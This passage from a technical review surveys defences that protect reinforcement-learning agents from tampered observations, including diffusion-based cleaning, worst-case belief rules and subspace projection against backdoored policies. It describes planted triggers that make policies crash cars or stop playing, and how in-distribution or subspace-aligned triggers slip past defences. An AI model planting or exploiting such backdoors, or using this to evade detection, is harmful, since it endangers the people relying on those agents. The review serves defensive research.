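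Xiong and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on both networks. For three of the attacks, they replaced π with π(den(·)) and added a term for the detector. For the optimal attack, they trained the adversary against the whole defence. The largest drop in return, compared with attacks that ignored the defence, was 28%, for Ant with TD3 under the opposite attack.

But in 23 of the 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, the return was higher under the adaptive attack than under the original. Hopper with TD3 earned 63% more under the adaptive version of the opposite attack. Xiong and colleagues say that the random codes make the defence hard to attack, and that fooling a detector and a policy at once is harder than fooling the policy alone. That may be true, but an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original attack, so a large rise in return suggests that the adaptive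 attack was badly optimised.

The attack's design gives two reasons to suspect this. If the attack doesn't trigger the detector, the policy acts on the raw observation, so aiming at π(den(·)) targets a network that isn't in use. An attacker would also do better to pursue each route separately and pick the more harmful result.

The paper also gives conflicting versions of the detector term. In the main text, the term reduces the gap between the observation and the detector's reconstruction of it, which would avoid an alarm. In the appendix, it instead maximises the gap between the clean observation and the detector's output for the attacked one. Since the attacked observation is within ε of the clean one, making that gap large enough guarantees an alarm. If the experiments followed the appendix, three of the four adaptive attacks were pushing the detector towards raising an alarm.

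The optimal attack avoids both problems because its adversary learned from the returns of the fully defended robot. This adversary lowered the return by at most 16% compared with one trained without the defence, which is the best evidence that the method withstands an informed attacker. But the return rose for five of the ten policies, by as much as 17%, so some of these adversaries had probably not found their best strategy.

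More recent attacks are designed to pass through unfiltered. Sun and colleagues train an autoencoder to recognise unrealistic frames, then use it to steer their diffusion model towards false scenes with a low reconstruction error. This leaves a detector based on reconstruction error little to flag.

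## Reconstructing the state from history with diffusion models

An autoencoder rebuilds an observation in one pass and usually returns one reconstruction. A diffusion model works in many small random steps, so it can return different reconstructions of the same observation. Some diffusion defences also use the agent's past states and actions, which can rule out a reconstruction that looks plausible on its own but doesn't fit that history.

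### Adding noise and learning to remove it

To train a diffusion model, the designer first spoils clean observations. Starting from a clean observation x₀, each of K steps shrinks the current values slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₖ:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ n

Here n is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every input. If ᾱₖ is the product of the factors (1 − β) over the first k steps, a single formula replaces all k steps:

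xₖ = √ᾱₖ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) n

A network then learns to predict n from xₖ and k, with the squared error as its loss. If n̂ is its prediction, one step in reverse is:

xₖ₋₁ = (xₖ − βₖ n̂ / √(1 − ᾱₖ)) / √(1 − βₖ) + σₖ z

The first term removes part of the predicted noise. The second adds a little fresh noise z, with a preset size σₖ, at every step except the last. Because of this fresh noise, two runs from the same input can end differently.

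An image generator uses enough noising steps to reduce x₀ to pure noise, then starts the reversal from pure noise and produces a new image. A cleaning function instead starts from the received observation s̃, treats it as xₖ for some small k, and runs only the last k reverse steps. An adversary's change is not Gaussian, so some designs first add a little noise to s̃ to make the disturbance more like the noise the network has learned to remove.

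### How many steps to run

The step k sets how much noise the model assumes is present. On the scale of the clean values, this noise has a standard deviation of √((1 − ᾱₖ)/ᾱₖ). If that is much smaller than the adversary's change, the model leaves part of the change in place. If it is much larger, the model also removes real details and replaces them with whatever was common in its training data.

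The Pong ball shows how the second error could happen. Suppose again that the ball covers four pixels in a frame, each 0.5 brighter than the background. At a noise level of 0.05, the ball stands out. At 0.5, the four pixels together are only two standard deviations brighter than the background, and well over a hundred other four-pixel patches of an 84×84 frame would look at least as bright by chance. The model would probably still draw a ball, since nearly every training frame has one, but possibly in the wrong place.

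*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) deliberately keeps the noise small, using a chain of only 10 steps. With the published settings, the noise level is about 0.01 after one step, 0.05 after four, 0.10 after seven and 0.17 after ten. The paper's tests use random noise of up to 0.15, so ten steps are enough if the model and the noise use the same scale. An owner who expected noise of 0.05 would start from about step four. The number of steps is therefore an estimate of the disturbance's size, much like a perturbation budget.

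### Adding the last few states and the last action

The diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without interacting with its environment. Such an agent cannot train against a live attacker, so Yang and Xu clean the observations before they reach the trained policy.

At each step, the network receives the noisy observation, the agent's last action and the last four states it reconstructed. The action and earlier states limit what the current state can be. For example, if a robot's knee was bent at a certain angle and the motor then straightened it, only a narrow range of angles is possible now. The method makes 50 reconstructions in parallel and passes their average to the policy, so a single outlier has little effect.

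The danger is that errors feed on themselves. A bad reconstruction enters the history, which makes the next one worse. Ordinary training doesn't prepare the network for this, because the history it trains on contains only true states. Yang and Xu therefore train it on its own output:

1. Draw a short stretch of states and actions from the recorded data.
2. Add noise to one state, and let the network predict that noise from the true earlier states.
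3. Subtract the predicted noise to get a reconstruction, and put this in the history in place of the true state.
4. Do the same for the next state, using the altered history, until M states have gone through.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the sum of the M prediction errors.

With M = 1, this is ordinary diffusion training. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the M = 1 version suffered more from accumulated errors as training went on. Larger values of M fixed this, and the gains levelled off at about M = 6.

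The derivation assumes that the agent knows its first state exactly. An adversary who tampers from the first step breaks this assumption, and the network then works from a false history.

### Scores under noise and attack

Yang and Xu tested DMBP with five offline algorithms on three simulated robots, using the same cleaning model for all five. They added Gaussian or uniform noise and also ran two attacks, each of which tries 20 random changes within an ℓ∞ budget. One attack keeps the change that alters the agent's action most, and the other keeps the change that leads to the lowest estimated value. When DMBP is running, the attacker cleans all 20 candidates and compares the results.

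The table gives scores for one algorithm, Diffusion QL, trained on recordings of mixed quality. A score of 100 matches an expert. Each arrow runs from the score without DMBP to the score with it.

| Robot | No noise, no DMBP | Gaussian noise of 0.15 | Action attack | Value attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 24.2 → 44.6 | 22.3 → 34.5 | 37.0 → 38.6 |
| Hopper | 95.7 | 17.9 → 72.2 | 9.9 → 38.3 | 51.2 → 62.5 |
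| Walker2d | 93.1 | 19.2 → 91.3 | 7.2 → 66.1 | 47.2 → 68.0 |

The attack budget was 0.15 for Walker2d and 0.10 for the other two. DMBP recovered most of the loss from random noise but less of the loss from the attacks, even though the attacks were weak. Twenty random guesses cover very few of the possible changes to an observation with 11 or 17 inputs, and an attack that followed gradients through the cleaning model would probably do more damage.

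DMBP also did worse with agents trained on expert recordings. With Gaussian noise of 0.10, it raised Diffusion QL's score on HalfCheetah from 3.3 to 39.8, far below the 92.9 the agent scored without noise. Expert recordings probably contain few examples of a robot stumbling, so neither the policy nor the cleaning model has learned to handle stumbles.

Cleaning sometimes lowered the agent's score. RORL is an offline algorithm that already trains for robustness. Under the value attack on Hopper, a RORL agent trained on expert data scored 79.8 alone and 59.4 with DMBP. Yang and Xu's main results don't include scores for DMBP without noise, so they don't show its effect on the clean return.

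DMBP can also fill in missing inputs. At each reverse step, it takes the known inputs from the real observation, with suitable noise added, and the missing ones from its own reconstruction. It then adds a little noise to the combined result and repeats the step to make the two parts consistent. With mixed-quality training data, hiding one to five inputs hardly lowered the scores. Yang and Xu intended this for broken sensors, but a designer who masks the inputs an adversary controls could use the same procedure to fill them in, instead of using a fixed value.

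All these methods require clean recordings for training. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses diffusion to repair a corrupted dataset before an agent learns from it.

### Keeping several possible states

Averaging 50 reconstructions works when they roughly agree. When the evidence fits two different states, the average may match neither.

Suppose a car's observation leaves it unclear whether a pedestrian is on the left or the right of the road, and the car's three actions have these values:

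| Action | Pedestrian on the left | Pedestrian on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | −50 | 10 |
| Steer right | 10 | −50 |
| Brake | 6 | 6 |

A cleaning function that returns one scene has to place the pedestrian on one side. If both sides are equally likely, the car steers into the pedestrian half the time and its reward averages −20. An agent that keeps both scenes can choose to brake, which is acceptable in either, and earn 6, only 4 less than an agent that knows where the pedestrian is.

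Sun and Zheng choose actions this way in belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. If M is the set of states the agent might be in, and Q(m, a) is the estimated value of action a in state m, the agent takes:

a = argmaxₐ minₘ∈M Q(m, a)

The agent finds each action's lowest Q-value across the reconstructed states in M, then takes the action for which this value is highest. If M contains the true state and Q is accurate, the chosen action is worth at least that much. Relying on a single reconstruction gives no such guarantee if that reconstruction is wrong. When the evidence narrows M to one state, the rule reduces to ordinary Q-learning and the extra caution disappears.

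The rule helps only if some action is tolerable in every candidate state. Without the brake, the car would have to guess, as it does when two states are within 2ε of each other. The rule also ignores probabilities. If the pedestrian were on the left 99% of the time, steering right would average 9.4, but the cautious car would still brake and get 6. Ignoring probabilities makes more sense against an adversary than against random noise, because an adversary can choose to create the unlikely case.

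Sun and Zheng tested the rule on a 10×10 map with walls, where the agent gains 200 points for reaching gold and loses 50 for hitting a bomb. A recurrent network generates 30 possible positions from the history. Under a gradient attack that could shift each coordinate by 0.5, the full method scored 176 on average. The worst-case rule scored −71 when it used random positions around the latest observation instead of the history. An ordinary agent that acted on a single position predicted from the history scored 45.7. These results support keeping several candidates, but the full method had also retrained its Q-function under attack, and each average covers only 10 episodes, whose scores varied widely.

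Venkatesh and colleagues found a similar benefit from history in 2026, on a smaller continuous map. Instead of a learned network, they used the map's exact rules of motion to track a box that always contains the true position. One of their two strongest attacks was a search matched to each defence:

| Agent | No attack | Matched search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.08 | −20.75 |
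| Worst case over the tracked box | 3.67 | 1.98 |
| Worst case over everything near the latest observation | −0.55 | −26.02 |

Without history, caution was worse than no defence at all. The tracked box avoided nearly all the damage and cost little when nobody attacked.

Attackers can also target the agent's belief. On a 5×5 grid, the cautious agent's average return was −159 against attackers that could not observe its belief and −435 against attackers that could. This difference shows how much a test can overstate robustness if the attacker doesn't know what the agent believes. Even the lower return was better than the −612 of an ordinary agent against attackers trained for it.

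Searching the belief took 2.3 to 34 times as long per decision as ordinary Q-learning, though the slowest case took only about a millisecond. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the worst-case rule only when the belief is wide or the best two actions are nearly tied. They have not tested this, but it might recover much of the clean return that the rule lost on their 5×5 grid.

### Cleaning Atari frames with DP-DQN

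Tracking every possible Atari frame is impractical, so Sun and Zheng's Atari method, DP-DQN, does not use the history to work out the state. It generates the candidates from the current observation with a diffusion model:

1. Record 30 episodes of clean play by a trained agent, and train the diffusion model on the frames.
2. When an observation arrives, run the reverse process to generate four cleaned versions.
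3. Choose the action by the worst-case rule over those four.
4. Starting from an ordinary deep Q-network, train the policy for another million frames under simulated attacks, with the same worst-case rule in its learning target.

During this training, the diffusion model also processes the true frames before the agent learns from them. The policy therefore adapts to cleaned frames, which avoids one weakness of putting an autoencoder in front of an already trained policy.

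DP-DQN has two versions. DP-DQN-O uses a standard diffusion model. DP-DQN-F uses a faster one that was repeatedly trained to do two steps in one, halving the number of steps each time, from 1,024 to as few as 8.

The table compares them with SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN at an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255. WocaR-DQN adds an estimate of the worst-case reward to its training. PA-AD is the learned attack from the rounding experiments.

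| Game | Agent | No attack | Projected gradient descent | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | −20.8 | −20 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Freeway | Ordinary DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
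| Freeway | DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.7 | 28.9 |

Both versions kept most of their score under attacks that defeated the trained defences. WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 in Freeway, but it had stopped responding to its observations and always moved forward, which is worth about 21 points. Without an attack, the standard version scored 15% less than the ordinary agent in Freeway, and the fast version 8% less. A defender who expects only small changes has little reason to use diffusion in Pong, because SA-DQN already keeps its perfect score at 1/255.

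Most of the protection in Pong came from the diffusion model. Under PA-AD at 15/255, the worst-case rule alone scored −21. An ordinary DQN given a single reconstruction from the diffusion model scored 18.8, compared with 19.3 for the full method. Sun and Zheng conclude that both parts matter, but a difference of 0.5 over 10 episodes could easily be chance. Presumably the four cleaned versions of a Pong frame are almost identical, so the worst-case rule has little effect. An owner who can't retrain a policy might get nearly the same protection from the diffusion model alone.

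Both versions of the defence run and train more slowly than SA-DQN. On one high-end graphics card, the standard version processed 6.6 Pong frames per second, or about 150 milliseconds per frame, while the fast version processed 93 frames per second and SA-DQN 502. Training the diffusion model and both stages of the policy took 49.5 hours for the standard version and 43 for the fast one, compared with 38 for SA-DQN.

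### What stands in for the budget

Sun and Zheng call DP-DQN agnostic to the perturbation level. This is fair for the policy, since all of DP-DQN's scores in each game came from a single policy trained under attacks of 1/255. But the cleaning settings varied with the attack. The standard version ran 10 reverse steps at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, and 30 steps at 15/255.

In Pong, the fast version had separate settings for each combination of attack and budget, though a real defender wouldn't know which combination to prepare for. Against projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255, Sun and Zheng added noise of 3/255 and ran one reverse step. With a budget of 15/255, they added noise of 10/255 and ran four steps.

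They reply that extra steps do no harm, so a defender who doesn't know the attack budget can run many. In a Freeway test at 15/255, too few steps gave poor protection, and further steps slowed the agent without lowering its return. But all of these runs used a small part of the full chain, so they give little evidence about when the model starts to invent scenes. Pong scores for one fixed setting against every attack would strengthen the claim.

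DP-DQN assumes that tampered frames look unlike anything the real game could produce, rather than assuming an attack budget. For example, a white bar in Pong always has a grey level of 236. An attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads the bar's pixels between 221 and 251, which never happens in a real game, so the model has an obvious error to correct. If an attack moves the ball to another legal position, the model has nothing to correct, as with an autoencoder. Sun and colleagues later designed their diffusion attack to exploit this weakness.

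Sun and Zheng did not use diffusion on their map with the gold and the bomb, because a false position there is as valid as a true one. They relied on history instead. They suggest combining diffusion with history against an adversary who can change the meaning of an Atari frame, but they did not build this defence.

DP-DQN also assumes that the clean recordings are representative. If the agent reaches a situation missing from the 30 episodes, the model could replace it with a more familiar one.

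### Offsets of unknown pattern

A miscalibrated sensor can shift every reading by the same amount for hours. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, treating the observation as the true state plus an unknown offset, oₜ = sₜ + b. The offset stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes, with no assumption about how it changes. The offsets in the tests come from real-world time series, not from an adversary, but someone who could recalibrate a sensor could produce the same effect.

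The FORL method uses the fact that a constant offset cancels when the agent subtracts one observation from the next. A diffusion model receives only these differences and the agent's actions, and generates states consistent with them. It starts from pure noise instead of the observation, which may be far from the true state.

For example, an agent in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall. It must have started three steps south of some wall, which in one of the paper's mazes leaves four possible regions. The average of the four could be a place where the agent cannot be, so a method that averages its samples would fail.

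To choose among the candidates, FORL uses Lag-Llama, a general time-series forecasting model, to predict the current offset from past ones. This assumes that the true past offsets eventually become available. FORL subtracts each of several forecasts from the observation to get a second group of possible states. For each coordinate, it takes the value from this second group that lies closest to any of the diffusion model's candidates.

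Ada and colleagues compared this with an ordinary offline policy, with the same policy corrected by the forecast, and with a version of DMBP that also had the forecast. The scores are averages over five sources of offsets:

| Task | Ordinary policy | Forecast only | Forecast and DMBP | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
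| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

Adding DMBP to the forecast helped in only one of these four tasks. DMBP is designed for small disturbances around the true state, and if every state in the history has shifted by the same amount, the history still looks consistent from one step to the next.

Even without past offsets, the diffusion model alone scored about two and a half times as much as the ordinary policy, roughly the same as the methods that had a forecast. FORL also improved on the ordinary policy when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode.

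FORL generates several candidates but acts on one state, so it loses the protection of the worst-case rule. Because it matches each coordinate separately, it could combine the horizontal position of one candidate with the vertical position of another and place the agent inside a wall. Ada and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles only additive offsets. An adversary who changes the offset at every step would corrupt the differences between successive observations, and FORL would then reconstruct the state from false movements.

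## Projecting observations to disarm a planted trigger

The cleaning functions described so far protect a policy that its owner has reason to trust. But whoever trained a downloaded policy may have planted a backdoor in it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a policy that drives a car normally until a particular sticker appears in the camera's view, then crashes the car. The sticker is the trigger, a pattern that makes the policy misbehave.

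The attacker has trained the weakness into the policy, so the trigger doesn't have to be small or exploit an accidental flaw. The user doesn't have the resources to retrain the policy and doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. Ordinary testing won't reveal the trigger, since the policy performs well until it appears.

A single appearance of the trigger can be enough to greatly reduce the agent's total reward. In a toy world from the same paper, the best first move earns nothing immediately but leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 99 if γ = 0.99. The trigger makes the policy choose the other move, which earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so the agent's reward goes up at the step where the attack happens.

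### Finding the safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and put a linear projection in front of it, much like the PCA filter of Mohan and colleagues:

1. Run the policy where the attacker can't interfere, and record n clean observations, ideally one from each of n episodes.
2. Subtract the average observation, and compute how each pair of inputs varies together.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the clean observations vary along them.
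4. Keep the first d directions, which span the "safe subspace".
5. Project every later observation onto this subspace, add the average back, and pass the result to the policy.

Suppose an observation has three numbers, the average is zero, and clean observations vary only in the first two. The projection then turns (x, y, z) into (x, y, 0). It affects triggers as follows, where "energy" means squared length:

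| Trigger added to the observation | What remains | Energy removed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| (0, 0, 500) | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0% |
| (3, 0, 4) | (3, 0, 0) | 64% (16 of 25) |

Only the trigger's direction matters, not its size. Projection removes 64% of the last trigger's energy, but the policy receives exactly what it would have received from (3, 0, 0), which may be enough to activate the backdoor.

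The projection removes useful signals in the same way. If the third number represents a warning light that never came on during the clean recordings, the policy will not receive the signal when the light does come on.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bharti and colleagues assume that every trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, and they call this the subspace assumption. The attacker may still choose a different trigger at each step, based on everything that has happened so far. Projecting the triggered observation gives the same result as projecting the clean one, so the policy acts as if there were no attack.

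Two sources of loss remain. The projection also removes some of each clean observation, and the user has to estimate the subspace from a limited sample. The theorem covers both. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + η

provided that

n ≥ C d B² L² K⁴ λ₁² (D + log(2/δ)) / (h² (1 − γ)⁴ η²)

The symbols mean:

- V* is the best possible discounted return without an attack, and V is the return of the projected policy under attack. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor.
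- D is the number of inputs, and d is the number of directions kept.
- λᵢ is the variance of clean observations along direction i, with the largest first. The gap h = λ_d − λ_{d+1} separates the last direction kept from the first one discarded.
- L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes.
- B limits the average length of the triggered observations.
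- K limits how often clean observations take extreme values.
- η is the loss the user will accept from estimating the subspace, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a fixed constant.

Recording more observations does not remove the first term of the loss, which is zero only if clean observations don't vary in the discarded directions. The second term, η, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

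B appears because an estimated subspace is always slightly tilted. If the plane in the three-dimensional example tilts by one degree towards the third axis, projecting the trigger (0, 0, 5) leaves a vector of length about 0.09, and projecting (0, 0, 500) leaves one of length about 8.7. The trigger's size therefore matters unless the estimate is exact.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone multiplies the required sample by 100 million. The experiments needed far fewer observations, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what makes the problem harder, such as a small gap or a long horizon, than for deciding how many observations to record.

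The guarantee also requires a finite L. *PolicyGuard* tests some backdoors that the attacker hard-codes as an if-statement, which switches to a harmful policy when the trigger appears. An arbitrarily small change can cause this switch, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the projection may still remove the trigger.

### Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, eight from each of the last four time steps. One of these bytes is always zero in normal play, and the trigger sets it to 255. The policy then walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the policy reads the usual 28,224 pixels. The trigger is a 6×6 square near the top left, which makes the policy stop moving its paddle.

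In both games, the projected policy recovered its original clean return despite the trigger once the user had enough clean observations. The tests used up to 24 observations in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout. Breakout needs so many partly because its safe subspace has about 20,000 dimensions, and n observations can span at most n dimensions. Each average return comes from only 20 episodes.

Bharti and colleagues chose d by keeping every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰, which gave 24 of 32 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout. The return under attack fell if d was much smaller, because the projection removed information the policy needed, or much larger, because the trigger got through. Because the Breakout projection keeps 71% of the directions, it would do little against the small pixel changes described in earlier sections.

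Bharti and colleagues did not report the projected policy's return without a trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, measured it while testing their own defence, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. They averaged over five backdoored policies per game. Each arrow runs from the return without the projection to the return with it:

| Game | No trigger | Trigger present |
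|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 142 | 8 → 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 238 | 19 → 325 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 4,941 | 150 → 6,180 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 932 | 146 → 853 |

With projection, the policy lost between 46% and 63% of the clean return. In Breakout, the projected policy scored almost the same with and without the trigger, as it would if the projection removed the trigger completely. In that case, the remaining loss must come from damage to ordinary observations. Chen and colleagues suspect this too, because the method projects every state, including unaltered ones. These results are much worse than the full recovery that Bharti and colleagues found in Breakout. A different subspace size or fewer recordings might explain the gap.

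*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses for three of these games, but its figures may not come from a separate measurement. The projected policies keep 47.7%, 39.0% and 54.2% of their clean return in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, exactly the same shares as in *BIRD*. The shares recovered under attack match just as closely, so the numbers appear to be the earlier results rescaled.

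The same paper reports that a thousand Atari episodes took 1.29 hours with the projection and 13.75 minutes without it. Preparation beforehand took almost an hour. The projection matrix for Breakout has 28,224² entries, or about 800 million, and each decision requires multiplying the observation by the full matrix.

### Triggers made of ordinary scenery

An attacker can defeat the projection by using a trigger pattern that the environment itself can produce in an observation. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call this an in-distribution trigger in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. In Breakout, it could be a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction. An attacker who can steer the game into that situation doesn't need to edit the observation.

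They planted such a trigger in a grid world where the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava crosses the map, and three more lava squares form a separate line. When the line and the river form a cross or a T, training rewards the agent only for stepping into that pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern, and when the pattern was present, it walked to it in 94 of 100.

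In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the projection against a Breakout trigger consisting of a single missing tile, in an arrangement that looks plausible but is practically impossible under the game's rules. The projection removed a simple square trigger but left the missing tile in place, and the policy's return under attack did not improve at any sample size. Varying the subspace's dimension up to 28,000, with 32,768 samples, made little difference apart from a slight improvement above 25,000.

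The likely reason is that tiles routinely disappear in normal play, so the clean recordings vary in those pixels and the projection preserves that variation. A linear subspace contains every weighted sum of its directions, including many scenes that never occur. The missing-tile pattern can therefore lie inside the safe subspace even if it never appears in the clean recordings.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the projection took several days to run, longer than training the agent. They turned to the policy's activations instead. On the lava grid, they recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes to find each neuron's normal range. Their detector raises an alarm if too many neurons leave their ranges during an episode. The best version set each range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, and caught 92% of triggered episodes with false alarms in 3% of clean ones.

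This detector needs access to the network's internals and, like any detector, a fallback such as a human driver. The 92% is somewhat optimistic because Vyas and colleagues compared 80 alarm thresholds using triggered episodes, which a real user would not have. They tested the detector only on the lava grid, so it is unclear whether it would catch the missing tile in Breakout.

### Radio-network controllers

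*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applied the projection to controllers that mobile network operators buy from outside vendors. The policy takes eight measurements, such as bitrate and signal strength, over 20 time steps, for a total of 160 inputs. It has two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it. The projection keeps 20 directions, so each decision needs about 6,400 multiplications, which is practical for a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds to one second.

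They planted backdoors by four methods and first restricted each trigger to the directions that the projection discards, which guaranteed that the subspace assumption held. The projection recovered 100% of the lost return in every case, even when they estimated the subspace from eight clean observations instead of 2,048.

They then let the triggers alter the measurements freely. To describe a trigger, Uddin and colleagues divide the length of its discarded part by its total length. By this measure, the trigger (3, 0, 4) scores 4/5, or 80%, although it loses 64% of its energy. The table also gives results for an autoencoder, the non-linear counterpart of the projection, trained only on clean observations:

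| Backdoor method | Share of length outside the subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Uddin and colleagues call this share the sole predictor of recovery. Four triggers are weak evidence for this claim, and in another comparison they report the SleeperNets figure as 7.5%. But the pattern makes sense, since no linear projection can remove the part of a trigger that lies in the directions it keeps. An autoencoder can sometimes remove that part, because it can learn which ordinary values occur together.

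These tests show little about whether useful information survives the cleaning. The correct action is always to maintain the service, so a policy that saw only blank observations would do just as well if it chose that action. One result suggests that what the observation contains hardly matters here. Uddin and colleagues estimated a second subspace from partly contaminated data, and it lay at an average angle of about 79° to the first. It kept almost entirely different directions but also gave full recovery from triggers restricted to the discarded directions.

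Contamination did matter for one of the unrestricted triggers, BadRL. When 10% of the recordings contained it, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero because the decomposition treated the trigger's direction as part of normal variation. Bharti and colleagues suggest that a car's owner could collect clean data by driving for a few days in an enclosed facility. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, are less optimistic about recording safely. They argue that a realistic driving simulator is often beyond a user's means, and that attackers can also use any simulator a third party releases.

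## Measuring what the cleaning throws away

In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, projection removed about half of each policy's clean return. The radio controllers would have performed just as well without any measurements, because one action was always correct. How much a cleaning function reduces performance depends on whether the detail it removes affects what the agent should do.

### Which differences matter

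Let Q\*(s, a) be the agent's expected return if it takes action a in clean state s and acts optimally from then on. Let V\*(s) be the highest Q\*(s, a) over all actions. An agent that takes action a in s gives up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) in expected return.

Suppose a cleaning function returns the same output for two clean states, s₁ and s₂. The policy then has to act the same way in both. The difference between them is task-relevant signal if no single action is best in both, and its worth is the smallest loss that one action can guarantee:

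minₐ max{V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a), V\*(s₂) − Q\*(s₂, a)}

In the earlier pedestrian example, knowing which side the pedestrian is on is worth 4 to a car that can brake and 60 to one that can only steer. The pixels are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the image alone how much a detail matters.

Small losses can add up over an episode. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) bounds the total loss for an agent that plans in a simplified world, where two states are merged only if the optimal value of every action differs by at most κ between them. Merging then shifts each action value by at most κ/(1 − γ), so the agent's choice is at most 2κ/(1 − γ) worse than the best one. Repeating that mistake at every step lowers the return by at most 2κ/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000κ when γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can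 exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if κ is below 0.005.

This condition is stricter than a finished policy needs. The policy loses nothing if the merged states share a best action and it takes that action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes five rules for merging states, which range from preserving each step's rewards and transitions to preserving only the optimal policy.

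### Same rewards, same futures

Bisimulation compares states by what follows from them. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. Few states in a realistic environment match exactly, so researchers use a distance instead. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give it as:

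d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))]

(They are not the Zhang and colleagues who introduced the state-adversarial MDP.) R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If c is at least γ, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most d/(1 − c).

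If c = γ = 0.99 and two states have identical futures, except that one brings an extra reward of 1 ten steps later whatever the agent does, their distance is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.009. Dividing by 0.01 gives the delayed reward's present value, about 0.90. The metric therefore captures a difference that has no immediate effect. But the agent can't influence this reward, so losing the distinction would not change its best action. Bisimulation preserves everything the agent needs to choose well, but it can also preserve distinctions that don't affect the choice.

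In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) find two weaknesses in the conventional bisimulation metric. It defines the reward gap too imprecisely to represent some distinctive situations, and it relies on preset weights for rewards and next states.

### What a cleaning function cannot add

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, limits what any cleaning function can recover. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. For a cleaning function g that reads only the tampered observation s̃:

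I(s; g(s̃)) ≤ I(s; s̃)

The output cannot carry more information about the clean state than the input did. This also holds for a diffusion model, provided its random draws are independent of s. If g also takes a history h as input, the limit becomes I(s; s̃, h). g can learn from training that a Pong frame nearly always contains a ball, but training provides no evidence about where the ball is now.

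If the ball is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, locating it takes three bits. A tampered frame that narrows these to two positions carries two of those bits. A diffusion model can still produce a complete-looking frame with one sharp ball, but the ball will be in the right place only half the time.

Cleaning can nevertheless raise the return, because the policy is a fixed network that may respond badly to s̃, and the cleaning function can put the remaining information into a form that the policy handles well. When nobody attacks, s̃ equals s, so a memoryless function can at best preserve the information in s. The number of bits lost is still a poor measure of the damage, because a bit about the ball's direction counts the same as a bit about the background.

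### Why reconstruction error misleads

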